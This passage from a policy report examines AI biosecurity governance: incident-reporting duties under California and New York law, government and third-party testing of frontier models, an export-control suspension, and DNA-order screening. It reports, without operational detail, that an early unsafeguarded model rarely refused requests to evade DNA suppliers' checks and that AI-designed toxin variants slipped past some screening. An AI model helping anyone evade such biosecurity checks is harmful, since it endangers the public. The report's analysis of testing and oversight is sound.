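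Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, so a jailbreak that Anthropic discovered and fixed would not count. The eleven months in which Anthropic's biological filters didn't cover its contractors apparently wouldn't count either, since nobody has found that any harm resulted. The state could still penalise such a lapse if it violated the company's published framework.

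New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it too relies on a published framework without prescribing a test of safeguards. It shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours, but a bypass that causes no harm probably wouldn't qualify under this law either. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Auditors could discover weak filters by attacking them, but could approve those filters if they only check whether a company followed its own policy.

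The companies have begun to separate legal compliance from their own policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California law and the EU Code, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). A company can legally drop such practices unless it has also written them into the documents the law requires it to follow.

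### Must a company report a user who wants a weapon?

Herald Business, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that no US law requires AI companies to restrict or disclose queries aimed at planning weapons development. That appears to be correct for individual queries. SB 53 comes closest to an exception, but it requires companies to report misuse only after harm has occurred, so it would not have applied to the users who asked ChatGPT about ricin and aerosols. By contrast, federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it.

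American law does address the problem to some extent. A large developer in California must describe how it reduces the risk of expert-level help with weapons, and it can face penalties for breaking its own framework. A company may also choose to tell the police about a user. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, the case for requiring companies to do so is easy to understand.

A duty to report every flagged request to the police would be a mistake because it would give them the names of thousands of innocent biologists and curious students. A narrower duty could apply after a trained reviewer finds that a user has stated an intention to hurt someone or has repeatedly asked for help producing a weapon. Even this duty would miss people who disguise their purpose, as the scientists in Anthropic's cases may have done.

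### What government testers can do

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before and after release and passes its findings to the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the results help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions". CAISI, its American counterpart in the Department of Commerce, also works with developers under voluntary agreements. Neither body can order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch.

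The access can still be extensive. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it gave the two bodies prototype safeguards, versions of its models with and without protection, internal documents and the live scores from its classifiers. This lets testers see why an attack failed, which most outside researchers can't do. But the company can change the terms next time. Testers who depend on its goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it in public.

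A recent private test shows both the value of such access and the time pressure. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model on 26 October, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version without outside filters rarely refused requests for help evading DNA suppliers' checks. It reported this four days later, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

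OpenAI fixed a serious fault because someone outside the company had looked for it. The versions with full production safeguards had refused those requests all along, so the public would probably have had some protection even without the fix. But SecureBio had less than three weeks from getting access to deliver its final report, and OpenAI had four days to consider it before the launch. A fault that took a month to find, or that required retraining, would have been much harder to deal with on that schedule.

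Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, with more access than outside testers usually get. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence. These evaluators would only advise, unless a law or contract gave them more authority.

A government can also use export law to stop a model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after the US government issued an export-control directive. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, so the interruption seems to have been short. The directive shows that the US government can take a hosted model out of use within days of its launch, but no order could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Export law also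 has no published standard for how well a model's safeguards must work, so a developer can't prepare for such a decision as it can for a test.

### Checking orders for DNA

Many routes to a biological weapon would require synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. This screening is the main physical check outside the model, and it works whether the customer got advice from a chatbot with safeguards, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, or a textbook.

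The legal basis for this screening is weak. Many of the largest suppliers screen orders voluntarily under the rules of an industry consortium. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework directed researchers with government funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace that framework, and the office missed the deadline. In early 2026 US federal law still didn't require suppliers to screen, although senators had introduced a bill that would. The UK has voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

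When screening DNA orders is voluntary, some suppliers don't do it. Screening also costs money, so a company that checks carefully may lose business to one that doesn't. Some laboratories now own machines that make DNA. Suppliers' checks don't cover these machines, so the manufacturer would have to build screening into them.

In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that some screening programs missed. The makers of most of those programs then updated them, and the new versions caught nearly all of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers ran the test on computers and never made the proteins, so they couldn't say how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

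Checking the customer should stop a novice with no laboratory or employer, the kind of person CB-1 and High are about. But a researcher at a recognised institute would probably pass, whatever the institute intended to do with the results. Trusted access to a model has the same weakness.
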